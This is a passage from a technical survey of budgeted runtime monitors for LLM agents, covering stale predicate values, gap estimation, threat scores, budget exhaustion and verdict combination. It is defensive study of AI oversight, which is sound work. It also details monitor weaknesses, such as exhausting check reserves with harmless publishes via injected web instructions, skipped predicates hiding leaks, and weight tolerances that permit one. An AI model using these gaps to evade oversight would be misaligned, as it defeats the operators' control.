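An expiry time turns an old value into an unknown one. With random selection and an expiry time of five steps, a predicate has a known value only 41% of the time. How long a value should last depends on the predicate. Consent to one bank transfer should expire as soon as the agent has made the transfer, while the name of the customer's bank can probably last for the whole run. Age is only a rough guide to whether a value is stale, because the value may change one step after the check or never.

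Linking each predicate to the actions that can change it is more precise. For example, the monitor can evaluate `sensitive_info` at every file read if that predicate is in the tool's must-check set. Alternatively, it can mark the value as unknown at each read and wait to evaluate it until the agent publishes something. This takes one evaluation instead of one per file, but the model has to read all the files at once. Waiting works only for facts that last until the evaluation. Either way, the builder has to know which actions can change which predicates. A shell command can change so many that the monitor would have to mark most values as unknown.

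Periodic refresh needs no such list, because the monitor evaluates the predicates in a fixed rotation. The table compares the schedules, assuming the evaluator makes no mistakes and the rotation is at a random point when the agent reads the key.

| Schedule | Mean wait | Finds a lasting fact by step 9 | Finds a passing event at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random per step | 9 steps | 0.52 | 0.10 |
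| Rotation, five per step | 4.5 steps | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Rotation, one per step | 24.5 steps | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| At every file read | 0 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A rotation of five predicates per step checks each one once in ten steps, so seven of the ten possible waits end by step 9. It does better than random selection because it checks all the other predicates before repeating one. However, it uses the whole budget. Rotating through one predicate per step leaves room for relevant checks, but a full rotation then takes 50 steps, which is too long to be useful in a nine-step run.

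### Estimating what happened in a gap

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks running programs against formal rules. Its monitors often miss events too. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), present the field from the perspective of partial information. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that this work also applies to language models, since a monitor can observe a model's outputs but not its full reasoning.

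Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, study programs whose monitors switch off at times to limit delay. They fill the gaps with a *hidden Markov model*, which describes a system that moves between states the monitor can't observe and produces events it can observe. A standard algorithm can learn the model's probabilities for each move, and for each event in each state, from complete recordings of earlier runs.

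A short example with invented figures shows how this could work for an agent:

1. The monitor evaluates `sensitive_info` and finds no secret, so the probability that the agent holds one is 0.
2. At the next step, the monitor skips the check. In earlier runs, the agent picked up a secret at 10% of such steps, so the probability rises to 0.10.
3. The agent then calls a paid service, which code can detect without a model. In earlier runs, it did this at 40% of steps when it held a secret and at 5% when it didn't.

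The call fits both possibilities, with weights of 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040 for a secret and 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for none. If the call itself can't bring in a secret, the new probability is

0.040 / (0.040 + 0.045) = 0.47.

A carried-over value would still be false. If the agent publishes its files next, and is equally likely to do so with or without a secret, it has a 47% chance of breaking the rule. After five skipped steps instead of one, the same call would have raised the estimate to 85%.

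Bartocci and Grosu found that the exact calculation often took over ten times as much computation as monitoring the events. That overhead defeats the purpose for ordinary software, but in an agent monitor a model call takes about half a second, and a small calculation like this one takes almost no time by comparison. They also describe two faster methods. One looks up the answers in a precomputed table, which may need a lot of memory. The other tracks a limited number of simulated histories and drops the unlikely ones, so it is less exact.

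Another of their ideas that suits agents well is the *peek event*, a quick look at part of the program's state at the end of a gap. Before a call to `publish`, for example, code could search the working files for keys in known formats. A match would confirm, without using a model, that the files contain a key. If the search found nothing, the estimated chance that they contain one would at least be lower.

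All these estimates assume that the agent behaves as it did in earlier runs, but an attack may change its behavior. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) shows how this assumption can mislead a monitor. In its example, a missing message was one of two kinds, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The next message fits the rules only if the missing one was of the likelier kind. The paper keeps that probability at 0.7 instead of raising it to 1, because the missing message may have been of the other kind, which would make the new one a violation. For the same reason, a safety monitor shouldn't rule out a history just because it breaks a rule.

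Each unknown value of a yes-or-no predicate doubles the number of possible histories. In the paper's example, two gaps in a row leave four possibilities, and 50 unknown values would leave about 10¹⁵. A builder would therefore need a small model for each rule instead of one model for the whole library.

### Reporting only certain violations

Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, do not use probabilities. They write each rule as a *finite-state machine*, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them when events occur. A machine for the running example could start in "clean", move to "holding a secret" when the agent reads a secret, then move to "error" when the agent publishes, and stay there. When the monitor misses events, it tracks every state the machine could be in and reports a violation only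 when "error" is the sole possible state.

If the monitor sees the agent read the key at step 3 and then misses steps 4 to 8, the machine must be in "holding a secret" or already in "error". If the agent publishes at step 9, the only possible state is "error", so the monitor reports a violation despite the gap. If the monitor also misses step 3, the machine could still be in "clean" when the agent publishes, so the monitor reports nothing.

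This monitor never raises a false alarm, provided that the machine and the record of gaps are correct, but it misses every violation that it can't prove. Kushwaha and colleagues show that no other monitor without false alarms could catch more from the same information. They also describe the opposite design, which reports a violation whenever "error" is possible. That design misses nothing, but it would report a violation whenever the agent published after even one unchecked step at which the agent could have read a secret.

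In simulations of the cautious version on 26 rules for Java programs, using random sequences of events, the monitor processed about 85% of events with the lightest losses and caught roughly 60% to 95% of violations, depending on the rule. With the heaviest losses, it processed 54% of events and caught roughly 15% to 70% of violations. An agent monitor that evaluates five of 50 predicates skips 90% of its evaluations, so it would probably catch even fewer violations if it chose the predicates at random. The simulations never dropped the event that creates the object a rule applies to, because the monitor can't track the object without it. Reading a file plays a similar role in the publishing rule, which is another reason to check for secrets when the agent reads a file.

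Keeping a list of possible states can make the monitor large. A rule with n states may need a monitor with up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, although the rules in the simulation had at most five states.

### Predicting violations with ProbGuard

A monitor can also estimate the probability of a future violation, which lets it act before the violation happens. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability from the current values of the predicates. In one of its examples, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates track whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of their values is one state of a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

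To build the chain, ProbGuard counts how often the robot moved from one state to another in recorded runs. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and on 31 of those occasions it turned the stove on at the next step, which gives a probability of about 17%. The program adds one to the count of every possible move, so a move absent from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero. While the robot works, ProbGuard computes the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. It can stop the robot or add a warning to the prompt of the language model that controls it.

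Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks, using 30 recorded runs to build the chain for each task.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but kept less than 18% of task completion. Warnings also did better on both measures than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. These results favour warnings for an agent that makes honest mistakes, though an agent under an attacker's control might ignore them.

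ProbGuard's results depend heavily on the threshold. In separate driving simulations, it raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but it flagged 75% of safe scenarios at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7. Its longest advance warning, 38.66 seconds, came at 0.7. The probabilities are also uncertain. A formal guarantee that they are accurate to within 0.1 would require at least 530 recorded runs of each household task.

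The ProbGuard paper doesn't test the method with skipped predicates. ProbGuard evaluates every predicate at each step, using code that takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. If a predicate's value were stale, ProbGuard would look up the wrong state and might report that a dangerous situation is probably safe.

A builder could handle an unknown value by averaging over the states that it allows. Suppose the probability of staying safe is 0.95 if the agent holds no secret and 0.40 if it holds one. With the earlier estimate of 47% for a secret, the average is

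0.53 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.40 = 0.69.

At a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene. With a carried-over value of false, it would use 0.95 and not intervene. To test whether averaging works, the builder could delete values at random from recorded runs and count how often the monitor still intervenes at the same steps.

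## Setting the budget and changing it during a run

At most steps of the running example, the monitor could manage with fewer than five evaluations. At step 9, when the agent publishes its files, the must-check set takes three of the five, and the monitor may also have unknown values from earlier steps to resolve. A fixed per-step budget therefore wastes evaluations at some steps and runs short at others. The operator can instead set a total for the whole run or let the budget grow when the agent's behaviour looks risky.

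### Budgets per step and per run

A budget of 45 evaluations per run allows the same total over nine steps as a budget of five per step, but it lets the monitor use more evaluations at some steps than at others. Suppose the monitor evaluates every predicate that is similar enough to the step, instead of a fixed number. If the agent spends eight steps renaming files and one predicate qualifies each time, the monitor still has 37 evaluations at step 9, enough for most of the library. But if the agent starts by reading long documents whose wording resembles many predicates, the monitor may evaluate nine at each of the first five steps. That uses up the whole budget, even if all five steps are harmless, so the monitor can't evaluate `sensitive_info` at step 9.

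The operator can prevent this by reserving some evaluations for irreversible actions, such as publishing, paying or sending an email. With 12 reserved, the early steps can use at most 33, and the monitor can still run the three model checks for `publish` four times.

| Budget | Left at step 9 after quiet early steps | Left after busy early steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per step | 5 | 5 |
| 45 per run | 37 | 0 |
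| 45 per run, with 12 in reserve | 37 | 12 |

The operator rarely knows in advance how long a run will be. If a run takes 30 steps, a per-step budget of five allows 150 evaluations, while a per-run budget of 45 allows only one or two per step. A per-run budget limits the bill and a per-step budget limits the delay at each step, so an operator who cares about both needs both budgets.

An attacker can also use up a reserve. Instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent publish four harmless files and then the one containing the key. It is safer to guarantee three evaluations for every call to `publish`, however many the monitor has already run. This removes the strict cap on the total, but at StepGuard's speed each extra call to `publish` adds only 1.8 seconds of checking.

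Time, tokens and money can run out separately. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage networks and cloud services, sets separate limits for tool calls, tokens, time and the risk of a forbidden change. The system can report that it stopped because a budget ran out. A monitor should also log when it runs out of budget, because an auditor needs to know whether it skipped a predicate as irrelevant or for lack of budget.

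### Budgets of risk

Some systems set a budget for the risk an agent may take during a run, rather than for the resources the monitor uses. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a gate estimates an upper bound on each action's risk. If the bound fits within the remaining budget, the gate allows the action and subtracts the bound from the budget. Otherwise, it blocks the action, replaces it with a safe default or asks a person. The bounds of all the executed actions therefore never add up to more than the starting budget.

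*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a similar test to an estimate of how bad the rare worst outcomes could be. If an action would exceed the remaining budget, the system has the agent propose another one. If an action would use up the budget exactly, the system allows it and then stops the run.

Harmless steps use little of a risk budget if the estimates are accurate, but they can use up a check budget just by resembling many predicates. Cautious estimates can make harmless steps use up a risk budget too. With a risk budget of 0.10 and a bound of 0.02 for each routine file edit, five edits would leave nothing for the rest of the run. The *Foundations* paper also warns that a risk budget doesn't necessarily make an agent choose better actions. If no safer action is available, the agent may just refuse.

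### QuadSentinel's threat score

QuadSentinel keeps a threat score between 0 and 1 for each agent it monitors. After each step, it updates the score with

new score = a × old score + (1 − a) × current risk,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the past counts. The current risk depends on the latest message or action and on which predicates are true. Yang and colleagues intend a higher score to have two effects. The monitor evaluates more predicates per step, and the referee applies stricter thresholds. They compare this to access-control systems that examine requests more closely as risk rises.

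They give no formula for how the budget should grow. Suppose, for example, that the budget is 5 + 10 × score, rounded up. The table shows three steps with a risk of 1, followed by three with a risk of 0. The budget shown is the one the monitor would use at the next step.

| Step | Score, a = 0.9 | Next budget | Score, a = 0.5 | Next budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.10 | 6 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Risky | 0.19 | 7 | 0.75 | 13 |
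| Risky | 0.27 | 8 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Harmless | 0.24 | 8 | 0.44 | 10 |
| Harmless | 0.22 | 8 | 0.22 | 8 |
| Harmless | 0.20 | 7 | 0.11 | 7 |

With a = 0.9, the score reacts slowly. Starting from zero, it passes 0.5 only after seven risky steps in a row, while a leak can take just two steps. With a = 0.5, a single risky step is enough to double the budget, but so is a harmless step that the monitor wrongly rates as risky. Earlier steps also lose their influence sooner with a = 0.5, and by the last row that score is the lower of the two.

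Neither setting helps much in the running example. Suppose the monitor detects the key at step 3 and gives that step a risk of 1, and steps 4 to 8 look harmless. By step 9 the score has fallen to 0.06 with a = 0.9 and 0.02 with a = 0.5, and either score adds only one evaluation. A threat score is least useful when the monitor has skipped the predicate that would have revealed the threat. If the monitor did not detect the key, the score probably never rose, because it depends on the predicates the monitor has already found true.

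The algorithm in the QuadSentinel paper selects and evaluates predicates before it updates the score, so a risky step can increase the budget only from the next step on. If the risky step is the publication itself, the extra checks come too late to prevent it.

A growing budget also makes the number of evaluations depend on the agent's behaviour. With this formula, nine steps need 45 evaluations if nothing looks suspicious and could approach 135 if everything does. An attacker could deliberately trigger the extra checks to slow the agent down or make it more expensive to run.

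### What the ablation tested

Yang and colleagues tested QuadSentinel on AgentHarm with and without the component that tracks the threat score.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.5% | 97.4% | 85.2% | 2.3% |
| Without the threat component | 86.4% | 90.0% | 81.8% | 9.1% |

These percentages fit a test with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. If so, removing the component reduced the harmful tasks caught from 150 to 144 and raised the harmless tasks blocked from 4 to 16. The drop of six catches could be due to chance, but the fourfold increase in false alarms is less likely to be. In this test, the component helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

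It probably did this through the referee. When the monitor wrongly treated a web search about dark net markets as illegal activity, the referee allowed the search partly because the agent's threat level was low. Yang and colleagues write that the monitor would have blocked the search without the threat component, and their explanation doesn't involve the number of predicates.

The experiments appear not to have tested the growing budget. According to the paper's appendix, the search returned five predicates in all of them. The selection step in the published algorithm takes the agent's message or action and the predicate library as inputs, but not the threat score. Yang and colleagues also list "dynamic expansion strategies" as future work, to address the risk that a violation depends on a predicate outside the top five.

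The experiments used an integer version of the score, a level from 0 to 4. The model is prompted to raise this level by one after suspicious behaviour, lower it by one after clearly safe behaviour and otherwise leave it unchanged, rather than to compute a weighted average. An agent that starts at level 0 and does something openly malicious therefore reaches only level 1, which the prompt defines as "slightly questionable or ambiguous behavior". From level 0, an agent must take at least four suspicious steps to reach level 4, which is for confirmed malicious behaviour. The ablation is evidence that telling the referee about an agent's history helps, but it doesn't test the formula or the larger set of checks.

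### Combining fast and slow signals

A monitor can react at more than one speed. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that computes two scores before each action. One estimates whether the action would do immediate harm, and the guard uses it without averaging. The other estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. The guard averages this second score in two ways, with a formula like QuadSentinel's and over a short window of recent steps.

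It then combines the three resulting numbers, x, y and z, with a *noisy-or*. Leaving out the weights that the guard applies to them, the formula is

1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z).

If the immediate score is 0.90, the long average 0.10 and the recent average 0.30, the combined score is 0.94. An ordinary average would be only 0.43, because the two low scores would pull down the high one. DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate score is high enough and puts it on hold if the combined score is high enough.

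Lin and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested the rest on ASSE-Security, a benchmark that includes data leaks and misused credentials. The full system flagged 77.2% of unsafe runs and 9.8% of safe ones. Without the immediate score, it flagged only 37.5% of unsafe runs. Removing the averaging had a smaller effect, and the system still flagged 70.1% of unsafe runs and 10.9% of safe ones. But most hazards in this benchmark come from a single action, which favours the immediate score. The paper has no such comparison for runs where the risk builds up gradually.

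DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call, so a monitor could run it before selecting any predicates and use its scores to enlarge the budget for the current step. This would avoid QuadSentinel's delay. Lin and colleagues use the scores only to stop actions, so nobody has shown that they work for setting budgets. Their thresholds also transferred poorly to some other tests. DreamGuard flagged 3.7% of safe runs on the benchmark that supplied its training data but 29.4% on AgentDojo. False alarms would matter less in a budget rule, since each would only add a few evaluations.

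### Controlling the time spent on monitoring

An operator may care more about the total slowdown than about the number of predicates. In *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, Huang, Seyster and colleagues describe a method for ordinary programs that switches monitoring off and on to keep overhead within a target the operator chooses, such as 10%. Overhead is M/R, where R is the program's running time without monitoring and M is the time monitoring adds.

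In the simpler version, a single controller keeps running totals of the time spent on monitoring and on the program's other work. Each function in the program has two copies, one with monitoring code and one without. Whenever the program calls a function, the controller checks whether the overhead so far is above the target. If so, the program runs the copy without monitoring.

A second version has a separate controller for each function or block of memory. After handling an event, the controller switches monitoring off just long enough to keep to its share of the time. For example, if its share is 10% and handling an event takes 1 millisecond, the cycle must last 10 milliseconds. If the event came 4 milliseconds after monitoring resumed, monitoring then stays off for 5 milliseconds. A main controller periodically adjusts the shares so that busy parts of the program can use time that quiet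 parts don't use.

Huang and colleagues used both versions to find the smallest and largest value of each whole-number variable in a file-compression program. The program updated some variables once or twice and one 2.5 billion times. The single controller kept close to targets of 10% and above. But at a target of 10%, it got no information about the range of the three variables with between 10 and 100 updates, because those updates all came during busy periods, when it had switched monitoring off. Separate controllers did better on variables with fewer than 100 updates and worse on those with more than a million. Overall, the two versions were similarly accurate.

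The controllers measure time but not importance. This is tolerable for a variable that changes gradually, because two updates close together often have similar values, so one can stand in for the other. In an agent's run, `publish` is more like the rarely updated variables. It may happen only once, after a long stretch of activity, and no neighbouring step can stand in for it.

Suppose an agent takes 3.75 seconds per step and each model check takes 0.6 seconds. Over nine steps, the agent works for about 34 seconds, so a 10% target allows 3.4 seconds of monitoring, or five checks in the whole run. If the monitor has used all five before the agent calls `publish`, a strict controller would skip the three checks for secrets, personal data and consent. Running them anyway raises the overhead to about 14%. A builder can therefore use the controller for optional checks and always run the must-check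 set. Bartocci and Grosu note that the method works with either a short-term or a long-term budget. A long-term budget, like any per-run total, can run out before a step that needs checks.

Even with monitoring switched off, the method slowed programs by 1% to 4%, because the controller itself takes time to run. An early version that read the processor's clock at every measurement slowed them by 23% without any monitoring. An agent monitor has similar fixed overhead, such as the time to compute an embedding for each step, and the operator has to subtract it from the target before deciding how many checks to allow.

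### When the budget runs out

If the budget runs out before the monitor has finished checking a step, the monitor can allow the step, block it, delay it or ask a person. The right choice depends mainly on whether the user can undo the action and how long the agent can wait.

| Response | Suitable actions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Reading files, small edits that the user can undo | An attacker can exhaust the budget first |
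| Block | Deleting many records, erasing audit logs | Legitimate work stops, and the agent may retry |
| Ask a person | Large payments, publishing, closing an account | Someone has to be available and paying attention |
| Delay | Scheduled uploads, emails that aren't urgent | Later steps may depend on the result |

When the monitor allows an unchecked file read, it should mark `sensitive_info` as unknown.

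Delaying a step makes more budget available only if the budget refills. A limit on tokens per minute refills, but a fixed sum of money for the run doesn't, so the step would wait until someone increased the sum. Delays can also reduce the amount of work. For example, if the monitor holds outgoing emails in a queue, it can check several in one model call.

### Execute, ask or refuse

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a guard model with 4 billion parameters to sort an agent's actions by a similar scheme. It executes an action, asks the user about it or refuses it. The training labels follow 14 patterns:

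- **Execute:** simple reads, a single limited change, and cases where an earlier step has already settled which object the agent means.
- **Ask:** missing details, unclear authority, ambiguous targets, unverified assumptions about the current state, and single irreversible actions with a high impact, such as a large payment.
- **Refuse:** leaking data, tampering with audit records, stealing credentials, targeting a person and disrupting a service.

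The guard computes the probabilities of executing the action, asking the user and refusing. If refusing has the highest probability, it refuses. Otherwise it divides the probability of executing by the combined probability of executing and asking. It executes the action if the result reaches a threshold, and otherwise asks the user. For example, probabilities of 0.45 for executing, 0.35 for asking and 0.20 for refusing give 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56, so the guard would execute at a threshold of 0.50 and ask at 0.68. The threshold that best balanced needless and missing questions was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

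On test cases from familiar services and existing benchmarks, Safety Sentry chose the correct response 91.0% of the time. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. The best of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7, which had not been trained on these labels, was correct 72.7% of the time. On an email service absent from its training data, Safety Sentry's lead was smaller, at 85.4% against 80.8%, and it asked about 16.5% of the actions it should have executed.

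If eight of a run's nine steps are routine and errors occur independently at these rates, the user would get at least one needless question in 34% of runs on familiar services and 76% of runs on the new one. People who see that many prompts may start approving them without reading, including the prompt about publishing the key.

The guard can also use notes about what the user has authorised, but these can become outdated, like other carried-over values. On 100 cases that depended on such notes, Chen and colleagues found that contradictory or outdated notes raised the share of missing questions from 5.7% to 12.0%.

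Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent itself, which used GPT-5.5. Over nine steps, Safety Sentry adds about 14 seconds, so it is a poor fallback for a monitor that has just run out of time. Chen and colleagues didn't test it in that role. The builder can still use its four responses by assigning one to each tool before the agent starts, so that code can look it up when the budget runs out. For a shell, the default should be to ask, except for commands on the builder's safe list.

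## Combining verdicts that disagree

A monitor's checks on a single step can give conflicting results. At step 9 of the running example, one rule might allow the agent to publish because the user asked for it, while another denies the call because the files contain an API key. A rule against publishing personal data might fire even though the customer has consented and the policy makes an exception for consent. A rule might also fire on an action that a model with the whole context classifies as harmless. Or one rule might return "allow" and another "unknown", because the budget ran out before the monitor could evaluate the second rule's predicates. The builder has to decide in advance how the monitor combines such results into one decision.

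### Letting the most restrictive verdict win

Under *deny-overrides*, one deny verdict blocks the step, whatever the other verdicts are. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to four outcomes. It runs several independent checks on the messages and tool calls of one or more agents. For example, one check uses code to test whether one agent may contact another, and another uses a language model to test whether a tool's output contains hidden instructions. The operator assigns a response to each kind of violation. *Reflection* sends the agent feedback without blocking it, *confirmation* waits for the user's approval, and *block* stops the action. When the checks disagree, MAS-Guard uses the most restrictive response. From most to least restrictive, the order is block, confirmation, reflection, allow.

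In one test case, a request expanded a quiz task for one student into access to every student's individual records. The agent's internal checks and the code that tests routes and formats both allowed it. A model that compared the request with the agent's assigned role returned a verdict to block, which was enough on its own to stop the request.

Kachuee and colleagues chose deny-overrides because it is deterministic and needs no further model call. Under this method, adding a check can never make the monitor more lenient. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, 27.1% of attacks succeeded without a guard. The rate fell to 7.8% with only the checks inside the agent, to 21.7% with only the model's checks of roles and messages, and to 4.8% with everything switched on. The checks evidently catch different attacks, and deny-overrides works well when they do. The experiment did not test other ways of combining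 the verdicts.

The main drawback of deny-overrides is that any single rule can flag a run, so false alarms grow with the number of rules. Chen and colleagues compared ShieldAgent with other methods, including rule traverse, which is deny-overrides in practice because it flags a run as soon as GPT-4o finds any rule violated. Rule traverse flagged 18.1% and 15.0% of the safe runs in the two halves of their benchmark. A single prompt with the whole policy flagged 7.6% and 6.6%, and ShieldAgent flagged 5.6% and 4.0%. These methods differ in more than how they combine verdicts, so deny-overrides may explain only part of the gap.

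A veto also gives a rule about an email's tone the same power as a rule about leaking customer data. MAS-Guard reduces this problem by letting the operator assign reflection to minor violations.

XACML, a standard language for access-control policies, lets an administrator choose among several alternatives to deny-overrides. The table applies them to two rules. The first allows publishing if the user asked for it, and the second denies publishing if the files contain a secret.

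| Method | User asked, files contain a key | Neither rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | No verdict |
| Permit-overrides | Allow | No verdict |
| First-applicable | Allow | No verdict |
| Only-one-applicable | Error | No verdict |
| Deny-unless-permit | Allow | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Allow |

Only-one-applicable combines whole policies, so each rule here would have to be its own policy. Under deny-unless-permit, one allow rule outweighs any number of denials, despite the strict-sounding name. First-applicable lets the monitor stop at the first rule that applies, and a builder can place an exception above the rule it modifies. But a broad allow rule near the top, such as one that permits every command beginning with `python`, stops the monitor from checking those commands against any rule below it. Cedar's method is stricter than any of these because it allows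 an action only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

Unknown verdicts need a place in the order too. Under deny-overrides in XACML, if a rule that could have denied the request fails to evaluate and another rule returns "allow", the result is indeterminate. An agent monitor can do the same. A known denial makes the unknown irrelevant, so the monitor needs to use more of its budget on the unknown only when every other verdict is "allow".

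### Skipped checks and exceptions

Suppose that rules only forbid actions, that each rule fires when all its predicates are true, and that a skipped predicate counts as false. Then every rule that fires in the selective monitor also fires in a full check. Under deny-overrides, the selective monitor can therefore miss denials but never add one.

Exceptions change this. The invented rule about personal data denies a step if

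`personal_data` and `publish_content` and not `consent_given`.

The last predicate is negated, so counting it as false makes the rule more likely to fire. In the table, the base condition is that the agent is publishing personal data, and the exception is that the customer has consented.

| Base condition | Exception | Full check | Exception skipped | Base condition skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
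| False | False | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| False | True | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| True | False | Deny | Deny | Allow (miss) |
| True | True | Allow | Deny (false alarm) | Allow |

Counting a skipped exception as true would remove the false alarm but cause a miss in the third row. The monitor therefore has to select a rule and its exceptions together. Similarity search is unlikely to do this by itself, because a call to `publish` shares little wording with a question about a customer's consent.

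The must-check set for `publish` already contains `consent_given`, because the exception is part of the rule. An exception that the policy states separately, such as "staff directory entries may be published without consent", is easier to miss. The builder of the dependency graph has to follow the links from each rule to its exceptions, and from those to any exceptions of their own. ShieldAgent's circuits can include such exceptions automatically, because they contain whole clusters of related rules.

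The monitor doesn't have to evaluate every exception it selects. If an exception needs its own model call, the monitor can wait to make that call until the base condition is true.

Once code has the predicate values, it can apply exceptions exactly, but language models often get them wrong. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, each paired with three versions of a written policy that had about 20 rules on average. In the simplest version, the rules are independent. The second version adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditional rules, which impose extra requirements in certain circumstances. The hardest version restates the second in the terms of a fictional framework, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety policies.

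In one conversation about collecting a named person's public social media posts, a rule requires the chatbot to explain that its guidance isn't legal advice. An exception waives this requirement because the user has a deadline, but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop until they have legal clearance. The chatbot did neither, so it violated the exception instead of the original rule. A conditional rule can instead turn an otherwise compliant answer into a violation. Here, one does so by requiring written consent because the user also asked about location data for research.

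GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases with independent rules, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with the fictional framework. These figures overstate the problem for a monitor, which can correctly block an action after finding one of several violations. The policies with exceptions probably also have more rules to read, and newer models may do better. Still, the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is a reason to have the model judge single predicates and let code apply the exceptions, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

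### Ranking the rules

With a ranking, important rules can overrule minor ones. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes one such system, which runs long-lived agents. A model first rates an action on several features, such as whether an email contains internal web addresses. Each feature has an importance and a magnitude of up to 5. The program then multiplies the two, adds up the products and divides the sum by the highest possible total to get a score. By default, it accepts an action that scores below 0.35.

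If the score is higher, the program turns the features into norms and compares them with the operator's norms. Each norm has a level, such as ethical, legal or professional, and a strength, such as "required" or "ought". If two conflicting norms are at different levels, the higher-level norm takes precedence, and the conflict is called *superordinate*. If they are at the same level, the stronger norm takes precedence, and the conflict is called *coordinate*. A required ethical norm of the operator always takes precedence, and the conflict is then called *absolute*. The program then goes through eight "floor rules", and the first that applies determines the verdict.

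| Floor rule | Applies if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conflict is absolute | Reject |
| 2 | A superordinate conflict is at the legal level or higher | Reject |
| 3 | The score reaches the reject threshold (0.55) | Reject |
| 4 | A feature is catastrophic and a conflict is superordinate | Revise |
| 5 | At least two conflicts are coordinate | Revise |
| 6 | The score reaches the revise threshold (0.35) | Revise |
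| 7 | A superordinate conflict is at a middle level | Revise |
| 8 | None of the above | Accept |

The advantage of this list is that any number of minor conflicts can lead only to a revision, while one serious conflict is enough for a rejection. Each verdict also comes with a record of the rules that produced it.

However, the program uses the list only when the score is at least 0.35. Rule 6 then always applies if no earlier rule does, so rules 7 and 8 never apply. Rules 4 and 5 give the same verdict as rule 6. In effect, the ranking can turn a revision into a rejection, but it can't clear an action that the score has flagged.

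A serious problem also never reaches the ranking if the score is too low. In one of Brady's examples, an email with four problems scores 64 out of 125, or 0.51, and the program rejects it under the stricter thresholds for email. An email with a single problem of the highest importance and magnitude would score 25 out of 125, or 0.20, and the program would accept it without comparing any norms. Springdrift has separate text patterns that block credentials in emails, but they can't recognise every serious problem.

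Brady also applies the second floor rule inconsistently. In one example, the user asks the agent to send a client an unreviewed report. The operator's legal norm outranks the request, so the program rejects it. In another, the user asks for research on European AI law. The same norm outranks this request, but the program accepts it. The explanation given is that the rule applies only when a request overrides the operator's norm, but in that case the rule wouldn't have applied to the report either.

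Brady tested all 7,056 pairs of possible norms. Every pair produced a result, repeating a run never changed the result, and strengthening a norm never weakened its position. He notes that the tests cover the rules' formal behaviour, not whether the rules make an agent safer.

If the monitor skips a high-ranking prohibition, a lower rule may allow the action, while skipping a high-ranking permission may cause a lower rule to wrongly deny the action.

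### Weighing the rules

ShieldAgent gives each rule a number as its weight and compares two possibilities, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't. Chen and colleagues use a *Markov logic network*, a model in which a situation becomes more probable the more weight its satisfied rules have. Let a be the total weight of the rules that hold if the agent acts, and b the total if it doesn't. With these as the only two possibilities, the formula gives

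P(act) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) and P(not act) = eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

ShieldAgent allows the action if P(act) − P(not act) is at least ε, a threshold that the operator sets.

Suppose the monitor has two rules with invented weights. "Do not publish secrets" has a weight of 2.0, and "publish what the user has asked you to publish" has a weight of 1.5. A rule that doesn't apply counts as satisfied.

| Situation | a | b | P(act) − P(not act) | ε = 0 | ε = −0.3 |
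|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secret, user asked | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.64 | Allow | Allow |
| No secret, user didn't ask | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.00 | Allow | Allow |
| Secret, user asked | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.24 | Block | Allow |
| Secret, user didn't ask | 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.76 | Block | Block |

In the third situation, the user's request almost cancels out the rule about secrets, so a small tolerance is enough to allow the leak. To ensure that a rule is never broken, the operator has to either give it more weight than all the rules that could favour the action, with a margin for the tolerance, or enforce it separately.

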